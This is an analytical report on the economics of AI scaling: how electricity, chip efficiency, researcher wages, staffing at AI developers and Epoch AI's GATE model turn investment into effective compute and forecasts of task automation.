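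Higher demand for electricity does not always raise its price. The IEA compared American states and several countries from 2019 to 2024 and found that places where demand grew did not necessarily have higher prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, new customers help pay for existing lines and power plants. Data centres are more likely to raise prices where supply is tight, or where utilities build for demand that never arrives. Regulators can reduce the effect on households by charging data centres for the upgrades they require.

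### How much compute a gigawatt supports

Power limits compute less strictly than it may seem, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The growth factors multiply:

**growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per watt.**

In Epoch AI's data, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record power capacity 2.3-fold, so compute per watt at the largest sites has grown by about 43 percent a year. This figure is rough because it depends on a small number of sites. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled, a similar gain in compute per watt of about a third each year.

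A forecaster who ignores improvements in compute per watt will underestimate future compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power, or about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic ordered from Google and Broadcom would support 3.1 million. If compute per watt improves by 33 to 43 percent a year until the end of 2027, the same power would support 5.6 to 6.4 million. The true figure could be higher because OpenAI's average includes older chips, but it also depends on the efficiency of Google's TPUs.

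The choice of ratio matters even more for the whole world. If electricity use in AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030 and compute per watt grows by 43 percent a year, AI compute grows about 18-fold. In 2025, however, Epoch AI's count of the world's AI compute tripled while the IEA's figure for electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half, which suggests that compute per unit of electricity doubled. If that ratio kept doubling every year and electricity use still tripled, compute would grow 96-fold by 2030. That rate is probably too high, because the two organisations count different sets of machines. Still, the same electricity forecast is compatible with very different amounts of compute.

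Companies can also replace the chips at a site to get more compute from a fixed power supply. If energy efficiency improves by 43 percent a year, new chips would do nearly three times as much work as those installed three years earlier, for the same electricity. The owner would have to pay for new servers, which make up most of the cost of a data centre, and might scrap chips that still work. When power is scarce, a chip that does more work per watt can be worth buying even if it offers less compute per dollar.

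Older data centres may need rebuilding before they can cool new AI servers, even if they have enough power for them. According to The Deep Dive, racks of AI servers now often use more than 50 kilowatts, up from 8 in 2021, and need new cooling systems. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator will have a peak demand as high as that of 65 households.

The useful work done with each unit of electricity has risen much faster than compute per watt. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years because both software and chips improved. But users have moved to more demanding tasks, such as generating video or running an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

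Gigawatt figures can also refer to different things. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site has a gigawatt of computing equipment and needs up to 1.14 gigawatts in total. If a company announces a gigawatt for the whole site, only about 0.88 gigawatts is available for the computers. A site with a one-gigawatt grid connection may use even less for computing at first, because owners often install the servers over several years.

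## Why research budgets overstate research effort

AI developers compete for researchers as well as for chips and electricity, and this competition can raise pay faster than it adds researchers. Economists noticed the same effect in government science programmes long before AI companies began offering seven-figure pay.

### Goolsbee's argument

The American government has long paid for a large part of the country's research and development (R&D). Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most R&D spending goes to paying research workers, and that higher pay does little to increase their number. So when the government spends more, a significant part of the money raises wages.

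He tested this with the Current Population Survey, which regularly records the jobs and earnings of people in American households. If federal money raises pay, pay should rise most in the occupations that depend most on that money. Pay did rise significantly with federal R&D spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*. This contrast makes a general shortage of engineers a less likely explanation.

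Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If such an estimate is 100 extra units of research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77. Federal funding also makes research more expensive for companies that don't receive it. A computer manufacturer, for example, has to match the higher pay of electrical engineers.

Studies of individual firms can easily miss this effect, as *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* (Van Reenen, 2022) explains. These studies compare subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones, so the wage rise drops out of the comparison because it affects both groups. Such a study can correctly find that subsidised firms hired more researchers, even if all the new hires came from other firms.

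In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) started from the same identity as for chips, with spending equal to the number of researchers times their wage. At $200,000 to hire and equip each worker, an extra $100 billion a year for research would require 500,000 more people, and he asked where they would come from. Students knew little about what scientists earned. When Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, none supplied its graduates' salaries, whereas seven out of ten business schools included them in their first reply.

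### Evidence since 1998

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) examined the results in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The number of postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates) in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent, and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13 percent. The NIH's main grants to individual scientists rose by 19 percent, from 6,266 a year to 7,450. American laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew steadily, with no clear jump.

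This does not prove that wages absorbed the rest of the money, some of which probably went into larger grants and equipment. Freeman and Van Reenen put more weight on adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly. They assumed that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the expansion, hiring 1,000 researchers in one year causes five times as much disruption as hiring 200 a year for five years. They also acknowledged that nobody knows how much research would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers does not measure their quality.

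The NIH case provides some evidence that the supply of scientists is not fixed. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had trained outside the United States. Van Reenen also thought immigration made a completely fixed supply unlikely, although he expected supply to be hard to expand in the short run.

The supply of researchers grows over decades. The United States had 5.3 researchers per thousand workers in 1981 and 9.2 in 2017. South Korea's figure rose faster, from 6.3 in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018, but even that was only about 5 percent a year.

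Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, used American patents from 1970 to 2019 to compare the number of inventors in a field with the stock market's valuation of its patents. When the average value of a field's patents rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14 percent. The increase was 0.17 percent up to 1995 and 0.07 percent afterwards. If the number of researchers responds to pay in the same way, the supply-elasticity formula implies that doubling a field's spending on researchers increases their number by 9 percent at an elasticity of 0.14, and by 5 percent at 0.07. The response to pay could be stronger, because inventors may receive little of a patent's value.

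An inelastic supply of researchers also gives established companies a reason to hire more of them than they need. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors call this defensive hiring. The established company sets a high wage that new companies have to match, so fewer of them can afford to enter and threaten its position. The tactic works best when innovations are small, entry is expensive and the new companies are not very good at research.

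The data fit the theory. In industries where established firms spent more on R&D, fewer new firms appeared, the established firms survived longer and productivity grew more slowly. But these are correlations, and an ageing industry might show all three for other reasons. High pay also draws people into research, but in the model the harm from deterring new companies outweighs this benefit.

Higher pay did not account for all the growth in American research spending. Between 2001 and 2019, researchers earned about 14 percent more than similar graduates, and that premium grew by only about 0.4 percentage points a year. Their share of total employment also rose, so the spending did pay for more researchers.

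### Dividing spending by pay

Since spending mixes the amount of research with its price, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, needed a way to separate the two. They divided research spending by a wage:

**effective number of researchers = research spending / wage of skilled workers.**

Suppose a laboratory's budget triples from $100 million to $300 million while the yearly cost of a researcher doubles from $200,000 to $400,000. The effective number of researchers rises from 500 to 750, so research effort grows by only 50%.

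The adjustment can reverse a conclusion about productivity. If the laboratory now makes twice as many discoveries as before, discoveries per dollar have fallen by a third, but discoveries per effective researcher have risen by a third.

Even with this adjustment, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling sharply. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

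The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the result as the number of scientists a budget could employ if all of it went on hiring them. Some of the budget pays for equipment and materials, so the result is not a head count. It also gives more weight to better-paid people, so a researcher who earns twice as much as another counts as two. This weighting makes sense if the higher pay reflects better work, but not if it reflects employers bidding against each other for staff.

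Estimates of AI research effort depend heavily on which wage the budget is divided by. If a developer's budget for researchers triples while AI researchers' pay doubles and other graduates' pay rises by 4 percent, dividing by AI researchers' pay gives 1.5 times the effort. Dividing by general graduate pay gives almost 2.9 times, because it counts most of the rise in AI researchers' pay as extra research.

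Dividing a budget by a single wage is also unsuitable when most of the money goes on compute. Suppose a developer spends 70 percent of its budget on compute and 30 percent on staff, and triples both. If pay doubles and the price of compute falls by a quarter, the developer gets 1.5 times as much staff time but 4 times as much compute. Dividing the whole budget by pay would give an increase of 1.5 times for both. Analysts should therefore divide compute spending by the price of compute and staff spending by pay before combining them.

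### Staff at the leading developers

In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger compared staff numbers from company statements, press reports and market-research estimates. In September 2025 he put them at about 7,400 for OpenAI, 6,700 for Google DeepMind and 2,300 for Anthropic. Epoch AI's lower counts use press reports but not market-research estimates. Since the end of 2023, the market-research estimates have put OpenAI's staff at about twice the number in press reports. Heninger did not know why the two sources differ, but noted that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had warned against the higher numbers.

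| Developer | Yearly staff growth, Heninger | Yearly staff growth, Epoch AI's data | Yearly growth in compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | × 2.0 | × 1.7 | about × 3 |
| Anthropic | × 2.4 | × 3.0 | about × 4 |
| Google DeepMind | × 1.4 | no estimate | no estimate |

Epoch AI's data give a lower growth rate for OpenAI but a higher one for Anthropic, whose early press counts were low. Heninger's rates could also be off by up to 0.4, because some of his sources give only the year of an estimate.

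Later figures for Anthropic are closer to Heninger's rate. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That was five times as many as at the end of 2024, according to 杨's *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026), or 2.5-fold growth a year. Its compute and infrastructure expenses grew much faster, reaching $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

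At both OpenAI and Anthropic, compute spending has grown faster than staff. Head counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort, because they include salespeople, lawyers and managers as well as researchers.

These growth rates are far higher than any in the studies of scientists, because one company can recruit from all the others. Heninger did not expect the three developers to reach a hard limit on hiring before 2033, though he expected shortages of particular skills. If his trends continued, the three developers would employ about 4.3 million people in 2033, two thirds as many as the whole American technology industry employed in 2025. Experienced AI researchers would become scarce much sooner than employees in general.

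### The contest for researchers

According to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), Anthropic's staff costs were about $107,000 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. This figure is the quarter's costs divided by the number of employees at the end of the quarter, so the true average was higher if the company was hiring throughout.

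Most of this was share-based pay rather than cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts share-based pay at $1.07 billion of the total. The remaining $0.63 billion or so, which includes salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, is roughly $475,000 per employee a year.

It is harder to tell how fast pay has risen. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except compute, including staff. In the first nine months of 2026, staff alone cost $4.8 billion, an annual rate of $6.4 billion. That is at least 2.2 times what staff cost in 2025, and the average number of employees grew by about as much. The cost per employee would hardly have changed if the whole $2.9 billion had gone on staff, but would have risen by more than 40 percent if only $2 billion had.

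The largest offers are a poor guide to average pay. Kabir reported that a researcher left Meta in September 2026, only a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $1 billion would pay for about 780 employees for a year. But companies usually pay such packages over several years, so Meta may have paid much less than the full amount. When a researcher moves from one developer to another, the industry's wage bill rises but its number of researchers stays the same.

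Some large offers may be defensive, but the AI market fits the theory only partly. Compute costs make entry expensive, which makes defensive hiring more worthwhile. But several large developers bid against one another, so no single company sets the wage. Innovations in AI have also not been small.

### Staff are a small part of the budget

Pay makes up a much smaller share of spending at AI developers than in the research Goolsbee studied. The table gives shares of operating expenses. The 2025 rows come from Epoch AI, and the last row comes from 杨's staff figure and Sacra's figures for revenue, compute and operating loss.

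| Developer | Research compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% together with other | |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 55% together with inference | | 14% | 31% |

If pay doubles and the number of staff stays the same, a budget that is 60 percent pay has to grow by 60 percent to buy the same research. Anthropic's 2026 budget would have to grow by only 14 percent, because pay is only 14 percent of it. Goolsbee's effect on total AI spending is therefore fairly small, and the price of memory can matter more. But the effect is still large if you measure research labour by spending on researchers.

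Higher pay also affects employers who cannot match it. A university or small company that loses a researcher to a large developer is in the same position as Goolsbee's computer manufacturer.

### Electricians and builders

Data centres also need skilled tradespeople, including electricians to install the cables, switchgear and backup power, pipefitters to install the cooling, and others to put up the building. Much of this work has to happen on site.

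Wages, like electricity, are a small part of a data centre's total cost. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the building and its equipment account for roughly $14 billion of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If construction labour made up a third of that $14 billion, a share chosen only for illustration, a 50 percent rise in wages would add $2.3 billion, or 6 percent, to the up-front cost. A completed but idle site costs its owner about $630 million a month, so the higher wages would be worth paying if they opened the site four months sooner.

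One project can get more electricians by paying more, but the trade as a whole grows slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen's formula for the number of scientists also works for electricians:

**workers this year = newly trained workers + (1 − share who leave) × workers last year.**

Suppose a region has 100,000 electricians, 5 percent leave the trade each year and 7,000 qualify, so the total grows by 2 percent a year. American apprenticeships usually take four or five years. If the region doubled its intake of apprentices today, growth would not speed up for at least four years, but would then rise to about 9 percent a year. In the meantime, extra labour must come from other regions, overtime or other kinds of work.

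Some of that other work is on the power grid. A data-centre developer that hires electricians away from a utility may finish its building sooner and then wait longer for a grid connection. Builders can reduce the need for local workers by assembling electrical and cooling equipment in factories, but crews still have to connect it on site.

The NIH doubling also shows the risk of training people for a boom. The NIH budget stopped growing after 2003, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value by roughly 7 to 11 percent. The number of grants fell just as many newly trained scientists were looking for permanent positions. Apprentices who start during a construction boom run a similar risk, which may discourage some from starting.

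### When AI does the research

Until recently, a developer could add research labour only by hiring people, but now it can also run more copies of its own models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does the work of improving AI.

In June 2026, Rolfes (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products. Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported that Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code contributions by September (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

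In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could be wrong about how much of a project Claude led.

By measures like these, a head count understates research labour. If people do as much work as before and lead 74 percent of all projects, the total is 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times what they lead. A forecaster who counted only employees would miss the extra 35 percent. That extra work is worth less if Claude mostly takes on projects that nobody would have paid a person to do, and more if Claude also speeds up the projects that people lead.

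The same calculation would be misleading for code. If Claude writes 90 percent of the code, the total is ten times what people write, but research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting results. If writing code once took a quarter of a researcher's time and now takes none, the researcher can do at most a third more research, however much code Claude produces.

Anthropic also valued its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay. Measured this way, that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026). In April its monthly value passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay. The German article *KI vor Menschen?* (2026) called this comparison a calculation trick, since Anthropic does not pay the list price for its own use.

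The objection is strong. Growth of 250-fold over eight months is about a doubling every month. At that rate, the September value would have been about 32 times the April value, or several billion dollars a month. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill was only about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. The list-price figure is evidence of rapid growth in use, but not of what the work cost or how useful it was.

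An outside customer can use list prices to roughly compare the cost of people and compute. Sacra reports that Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens. An average Anthropic employee costs $1.3 million a year, which would buy about 26 billion output tokens at that price, not counting the cost of input tokens. How much research those tokens would produce depends on the task and on how much of the output a person has to check.

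AI labour runs on chips, so part of a developer's compute bill now pays for work that would once have appeared under staff costs. A company that spends a small share of its budget on staff may therefore still use a lot of research labour. Dividing the budget by human pay also becomes a less reliable way to estimate research effort, because AI does a growing part of the work, and the price of AI labour can fall while salaries rise.

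A developer with spare chips can expand AI labour faster than human labour. Training a scientist takes years, whereas the developer can start another thousand copies of a model within minutes. Without spare chips, it has to run those copies on chips it would otherwise use for training runs, experiments or paying customers. A shortage of chips or electricity therefore limits research labour as well as computing power.

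## How economic models turn investment into effective compute

To predict how an investment will affect AI progress, forecasters have to combine chip prices, delays, research and software progress in one calculation. The simplest method is growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. *GATE* is a more ambitious model, designed to predict how costs and research respond when spending changes.

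### Growth accounting for the largest training runs

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on the run times the compute that each dollar buys. It follows that

**growth in a run's compute = growth in spending on the run × growth in compute per dollar.**

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute. The match is partly luck, because the chip figures start three years later and exclude inflation.

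On a logarithmic scale, where the sources of growth add up, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute. If spending on training runs stopped growing, better chips alone would take four years to produce the increase that now takes one. Epoch AI found that over a longer period, since 2010, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year, also mostly because developers spent more.

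A developer can increase spending on its largest run faster than its total budget by giving that run a larger share of its compute. The share depends on time as well as on the number of chips. A run that occupies half of a developer's chips for six months uses a quarter of the year's compute. For a single developer,

**growth in a run's compute = growth in compute spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in the run's share.**

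OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, and its compute about fourfold. If the compute used in its largest training run grew fivefold a year, that run's share of the company's compute would grow by a quarter each year. Starting from an illustrative 10 percent, the share would reach 100 percent after about ten years. If the company's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the share would double each year and reach 100 percent in just over three years.

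Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into physical factors, using the ten largest models at each point in time. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Source | Yearly growth | Range | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | × 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Longer training | × 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | × 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6, but training compute in the same data grew 4.2-fold a year. The gap arises because many models' records lack one or more of the three figures. For models with complete records, the product is 4.3.

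Training time cannot keep growing for long. A run that lasts a year uses older chips and methods than a shorter run that starts six months later, so beyond a certain length, starting later gives better results. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Adding chips would put more pressure on supply, because a three-month run needs three times as many chips as a nine-month run that does the same work.

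### The price of effective compute

Growth accounting cannot show what would happen if spending doubled, because it takes the price of compute as given. In *GATE*, that price depends on the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research.

Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that one dollar's worth of chips can perform. Software efficiency, S, is the number of effective operations that each real operation is worth, compared with the start of 2025. The cost of one unit of effective compute per year is therefore

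**1 / (H × S).**

The model starts with H at 10¹⁸ and S at 1. By default, H initially grows by 27.5 percent a year and S by 70 percent. After one year, a dollar would buy 1.275 × 1.7 ≈ 2.2 times as much effective compute, so the price of effective compute would fall by 54 percent. The default growth rate for hardware now looks low compared with the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

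Both growth rates depend on research:

**growth of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × (hardware research spending)^λ_H**

**growth of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × (software research spending)^λ_S**

The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research spending rises. The exponent φ makes further gains harder as efficiency rises, in line with the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. The factor θ scales the result to match today's growth.

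By default λ is 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling the research budget makes efficiency grow only about 10 percent faster. Hardware efficiency growth, for example, would rise from 27.5 to about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI obtained the 0.14 by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 is a rough estimate of the return to extra research work, based mainly on the development of the chess program Stockfish. The 0.35 accounts for the rise in pay and other research prices when budgets grow. Doubling the budget then buys 27 percent more research, which speeds up progress by 10 percent.

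A power of 0.35 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.54 in the supply-elasticity formula used earlier for memory chips. The supply of researchers may be much less elastic than that. If its elasticity is 0.14, as it is for the number of inventors in the American patent data, doubling the research budget would speed up progress by only about 3.5 percent.

In the long run the ratio of λ to φ matters more than λ alone. If research spending grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at

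**(λ / φ) × the growth rate of research spending.**

Epoch AI's current documentation sets this ratio at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The exponents in the 2025 paper give lower ratios, 1.8 and 0.44, because the paper reduces λ to account for rising prices but leaves φ unchanged. If software research spending grew by 20 percent a year, software efficiency would eventually grow by 25 percent a year with the documentation's ratio and 9 percent a year with the paper's.

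In *GATE*, hardware and software progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling. *GATE* assumes that hardware can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and each tenfold gain removes a fifth of the original growth rate. For software, the default ceiling is a 10,000-fold gain, so growth halves after a hundredfold improvement. The software ceiling is unknown, and Epoch AI considers anything from a hundredfold to a trillionfold gain plausible.

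### Research measured in dollars

These equations do not include researchers or compute for experiments as separate quantities. A fixed exponent of 0.35 replaces the wage adjustment that economists usually make. Because it is fixed, the exponent cannot account for changes in the labour market, and it would not reflect a large fall in the cost of research if AI models took over much of the work.

Another weakness is that the starting figure for software research counts only salaries. Epoch AI assumed 50,000 researchers worldwide at $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year. OpenAI alone spent about that much on research and training compute in 2024. The omission has no visible effect at first, because Epoch AI chooses the factor θ to match current progress. But the model predicts the same gain from another $5 billion whether the money pays for salaries or chips. Models that treat researchers and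 compute as separate inputs can distinguish the two cases.

### Old chips and new chips

Better software makes every existing chip more useful, so investors who have already bought chips still gain from it. They have to buy new chips to gain from better hardware.

*GATE* assumes that 30 percent of the chip stock wears out each year. If a company starts the year with chips worth 100 units of compute, loses 30 of them, and spends enough to buy 50 more at the current hardware efficiency, it ends the year with 120 units.

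| | Surviving chips | New chips | Total effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Hardware efficiency doubles | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| Software efficiency doubles | 140 | 100 | 240 |

Doubling software efficiency doubles the total, but doubling hardware efficiency raises it by only 42 percent. The gap narrows when the stock grows quickly, because a larger share of the chips is new. If the company bought 230 units instead of 50, tripling its original stock, doubling hardware efficiency would raise the total by 77 percent.

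For the world's stock of effective compute, C, *GATE* combines these effects in one equation:

**yearly change in C = (growth rate of S × C) − (0.3 × C) + (chips bought × H × S).**

"Chips bought" is what the new chips would have cost without the extra expense of expanding quickly.

The 30 percent rate is an estimate from one machine, the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019 and whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average. Replacement units installed in 2017 often lasted longer than three years. A 30 percent rate implies an average life of 3.3 years, near the low end of the three to seven years that owners might use today's AI servers.

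The model also has an upper limit on usable compute, because chips turn electricity into heat. With a limit L,

**usable compute = Q / (1 + Q/L),**

where Q is the compute of all the world's chips. At Q = L, only half is usable. Epoch AI sets L at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. It assumes the most efficient chips that current technology could allow, using an amount of energy equal to 1 percent of the heat the Earth gives off.

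The 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at full speed. The limit is 400 million times higher, and reaching it would take eighteen years even if the world's compute tripled every year. *GATE* has no equation for electricity supply or grid connections.

### The cost of expanding quickly

Shortages enter the model through adjustment costs. Let x be the compute added in a year, as a multiple of the compute that already exists. Without adjustment costs, adding it would cost x × Q / H. *GATE* sets the actual cost at

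**Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1].**

A higher χ makes the cost rise more steeply, while a is the number of years over which the stock can roughly double before adjustment costs become severe. Dividing the actual cost by the frictionless cost gives the multiple that buyers pay:

**[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x).**

With χ = 3 and a = 1, doubling the existing stock of compute costs (2³ − 1) / 3, or about 2.3 times the frictionless price, and tripling it costs (3³ − 1) / 6, or about 4.3 times. These are the mildest values in the range Epoch AI recommends. The defaults, χ = 4 and a = 2, raise the cost far more.

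| Compute added, relative to existing stock | χ = 3, a = 1 | χ = 4, a = 2 (default) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 3.8 |
| 1 | × 2.3 | × 10 |
| 2 | × 4.3 | × 39 |

At the default values, raising x from 1 to 2 increases total spending 7.8-fold. This is close to the eightfold increase that the supply-elasticity formula gives for doubling the quantity at an elasticity of 0.5.

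*GATE*'s price multiples do not fit the evidence from 2025. The world's AI compute tripled that year, so buyers added twice the existing stock. For that much growth, the model sets the price at 39 times its frictionless level, which is based on what an H100 cost at the time. An H100 would therefore have cost more than a million dollars, but buyers paid about $26,000. Treating the growth as continuous instead of as a single yearly step lowers the multiple, but it stays above ten.

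A low starting stock offsets part of the error. *GATE* begins with about 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, whereas Epoch AI's later chip counts suggest a peak of more than 10²⁹ at the end of 2024. Because the initial stock is small, the model's starting investment of $200 billion a year adds about 1.3 times the existing compute, a believable growth rate. The formula therefore works better for estimating growth at spending levels near today's than for estimating the price of a chip. There is no evidence to check it against at spending levels a hundred times higher.

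The formula also treats the whole extra cost as output that the world can no longer consume or invest elsewhere. In a real shortage, much of the extra money goes as profit to chip and memory makers, who can spend it again. *GATE* cannot separate lost output from profit because it has no competing companies and produces no market prices.

### Delays that money can remove

*GATE* has no explicit construction delay. Epoch AI chose a = 2 because a new chip factory takes about two years to build, but in the model this only makes fast expansion more expensive. A planner willing to pay ten times the frictionless price can double the stock within a year.

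Under this formula, slower expansion costs less. If the planner doubles the stock in equal steps over two years instead of in one year, the cost, ignoring wear, falls from 10 times the original stock's frictionless value to about 3.1 times. A forecaster might therefore get a realistic pace of expansion from *GATE* when spending is moderate.

The difference between a cost and a delay becomes important when spending is very high. Epoch AI forecast longer lead times in 2025 and noted that waiting for new factories and data centres would moderate *GATE*'s predictions. Up to late 2026 that forecast proved too pessimistic, but only for developers whose spending grew three- or fourfold a year rather than a hundredfold.

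### From effective compute to automated tasks

*GATE* converts effective compute into economic value by ranking all paid tasks by how much training compute AI needs to perform them. By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and the share starts rising once effective training compute reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase then adds 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

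For harder tasks, *GATE* allows up to 100,000 times more inference compute, which by default is equivalent to making the training run 316 times larger. The last column shows the training run that developers would need if they used the maximum inference compute.

| Effective training compute, including inference | Tasks AI can do | Training run needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% | 10²⁸ |
| 3 × 10³² | 40% | 10³⁰ |
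| 3 × 10³⁴ | 70% | 10³² |
| 3 × 10³⁶ | 100% | 10³⁴ |

In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If raw compute kept growing fivefold a year and software efficiency kept growing 70 percent a year, the largest run would pass 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute around the end of 2026 and 10³⁴ in 2033. But the cost of the largest run would also have to keep growing 3.5-fold a year, or nearly 20,000-fold by 2033. If the largest run cost $100 million in 2025, the largest in 2033 would cost almost $2 trillion.

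The requirement for full automation is very uncertain. It comes from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with the human brain and evolution. *GATE* accepts values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. On the same trends, AI could do every task by 2029 at the low end of that range and by 2038 at the high end, rather than by 2033. Claude's growing share of the research work at Anthropic is some evidence that automation started earlier than the default setting implies, though this evidence comes from one unusual employer.

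A task that can be automated may still be expensive to automate. *GATE* assumes that matching one worker takes 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At the 2025 price of compute, the chips needed would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest. If the trained model is ten times too small for a task, the inference needed rises a hundredfold. A planner with a fixed stock of chips must therefore choose between training a larger model, which reduces the inference needed for hard tasks, and running more copies of the current one.

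*GATE* treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output in the rest of the economy. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and workers stay in their present jobs, the economy's total labour input in the model rises only 1.9-fold.

Some software advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones, and others add new abilities without reducing that compute, but effective compute combines both into a single number. That number also doesn't reflect shortages of training data. Using it means assuming that more chips always help, although some steps in training must happen one after another. *GATE* cites a 2024 study which found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. If that is right, the limit would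 begin to matter in the part of the table where automation is supposed to take off.

### Davidson's 2023 model

*GATE* builds on a compute-centred model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. Like that model, it links the share of automated tasks to training compute and uses a "FLOP gap", the distance between the compute at which AI starts to affect the economy significantly and the compute needed to automate everything. A small gap means a sudden transition, because only a few tenfold increases in compute separate the two points. *GATE*'s default gap is about six tenfold increases.

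The hardware research ratio of 5.2 also comes from Davidson, who estimated it from graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022. In both models, full automation takes around 10³⁶ FLOP of training compute. Davidson was more optimistic about software. He compared that requirement with the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which would leave room for a trillionfold gain in efficiency. *GATE* allows a 10,000-fold gain by default.

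In Davidson's model, users mostly set the growth of investment themselves, whereas *GATE* calculates the investment that would be best for the average household over time.

### Why the planner would invest $25 trillion

When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, the model's optimal level of AI investment was about 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported an optimum of $25 trillion for 2025. By comparison, the planned investment in OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest at the time, was $500 billion.

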